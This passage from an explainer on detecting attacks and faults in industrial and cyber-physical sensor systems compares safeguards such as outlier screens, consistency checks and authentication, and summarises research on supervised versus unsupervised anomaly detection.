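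| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier screen | Unfamiliar readings, whatever the cause | Changes that stay within normal operation |
| Consistency check | Readings that contradict another sensor or the physics | Errors that affect all the compared readings alike |
| Authentication | Forged or altered messages | Wrong readings from a genuine sensor |

Authentication prevents some attacks, so it should come first where the hardware allows it. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) points out that many plants use old communication protocols that are expensive or unrealistic to replace. A detector is much easier to add to such plants.

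### What reviews conclude about unsupervised methods

Moriano and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and described unsupervised detection as the most popular "second line of defense". They found that researchers often adapt either the data processing or the model to new conditions, but rarely both.

Researchers disagree on whether labelled attacks are worth collecting. On data from a small gas pipeline, Wolsing and colleagues found that a supervised random forest caught 99 per cent of attack messages after training on about 48,000 examples, but only 44 per cent after training on 5,000. They suspect that the forest mostly memorised particular attacks, and consider such detectors unrealistic for real plants. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, their small supervised network scored 39 per cent higher on average,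 across five datasets, than detectors fitted to clean data. The standard version also uses data from after the point being scored, which a live screen doesn't have, but they tested another version that uses only past data.

These findings are compatible if future attacks resemble recorded ones in the second study but not in the first, although neither study shows this. An engineer can use a few recorded incidents to test an unsupervised screen, or to train a second detector that runs alongside it.

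Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, argue that telling attacks from faults is often impractical while a system is running, and that monitoring should cover both. The response to an alarm must then work for both. For example, if the lander switches to a second height sensor when the first one's reading looks wrong, the second should have its own connection, in case someone is altering the first one's messages.
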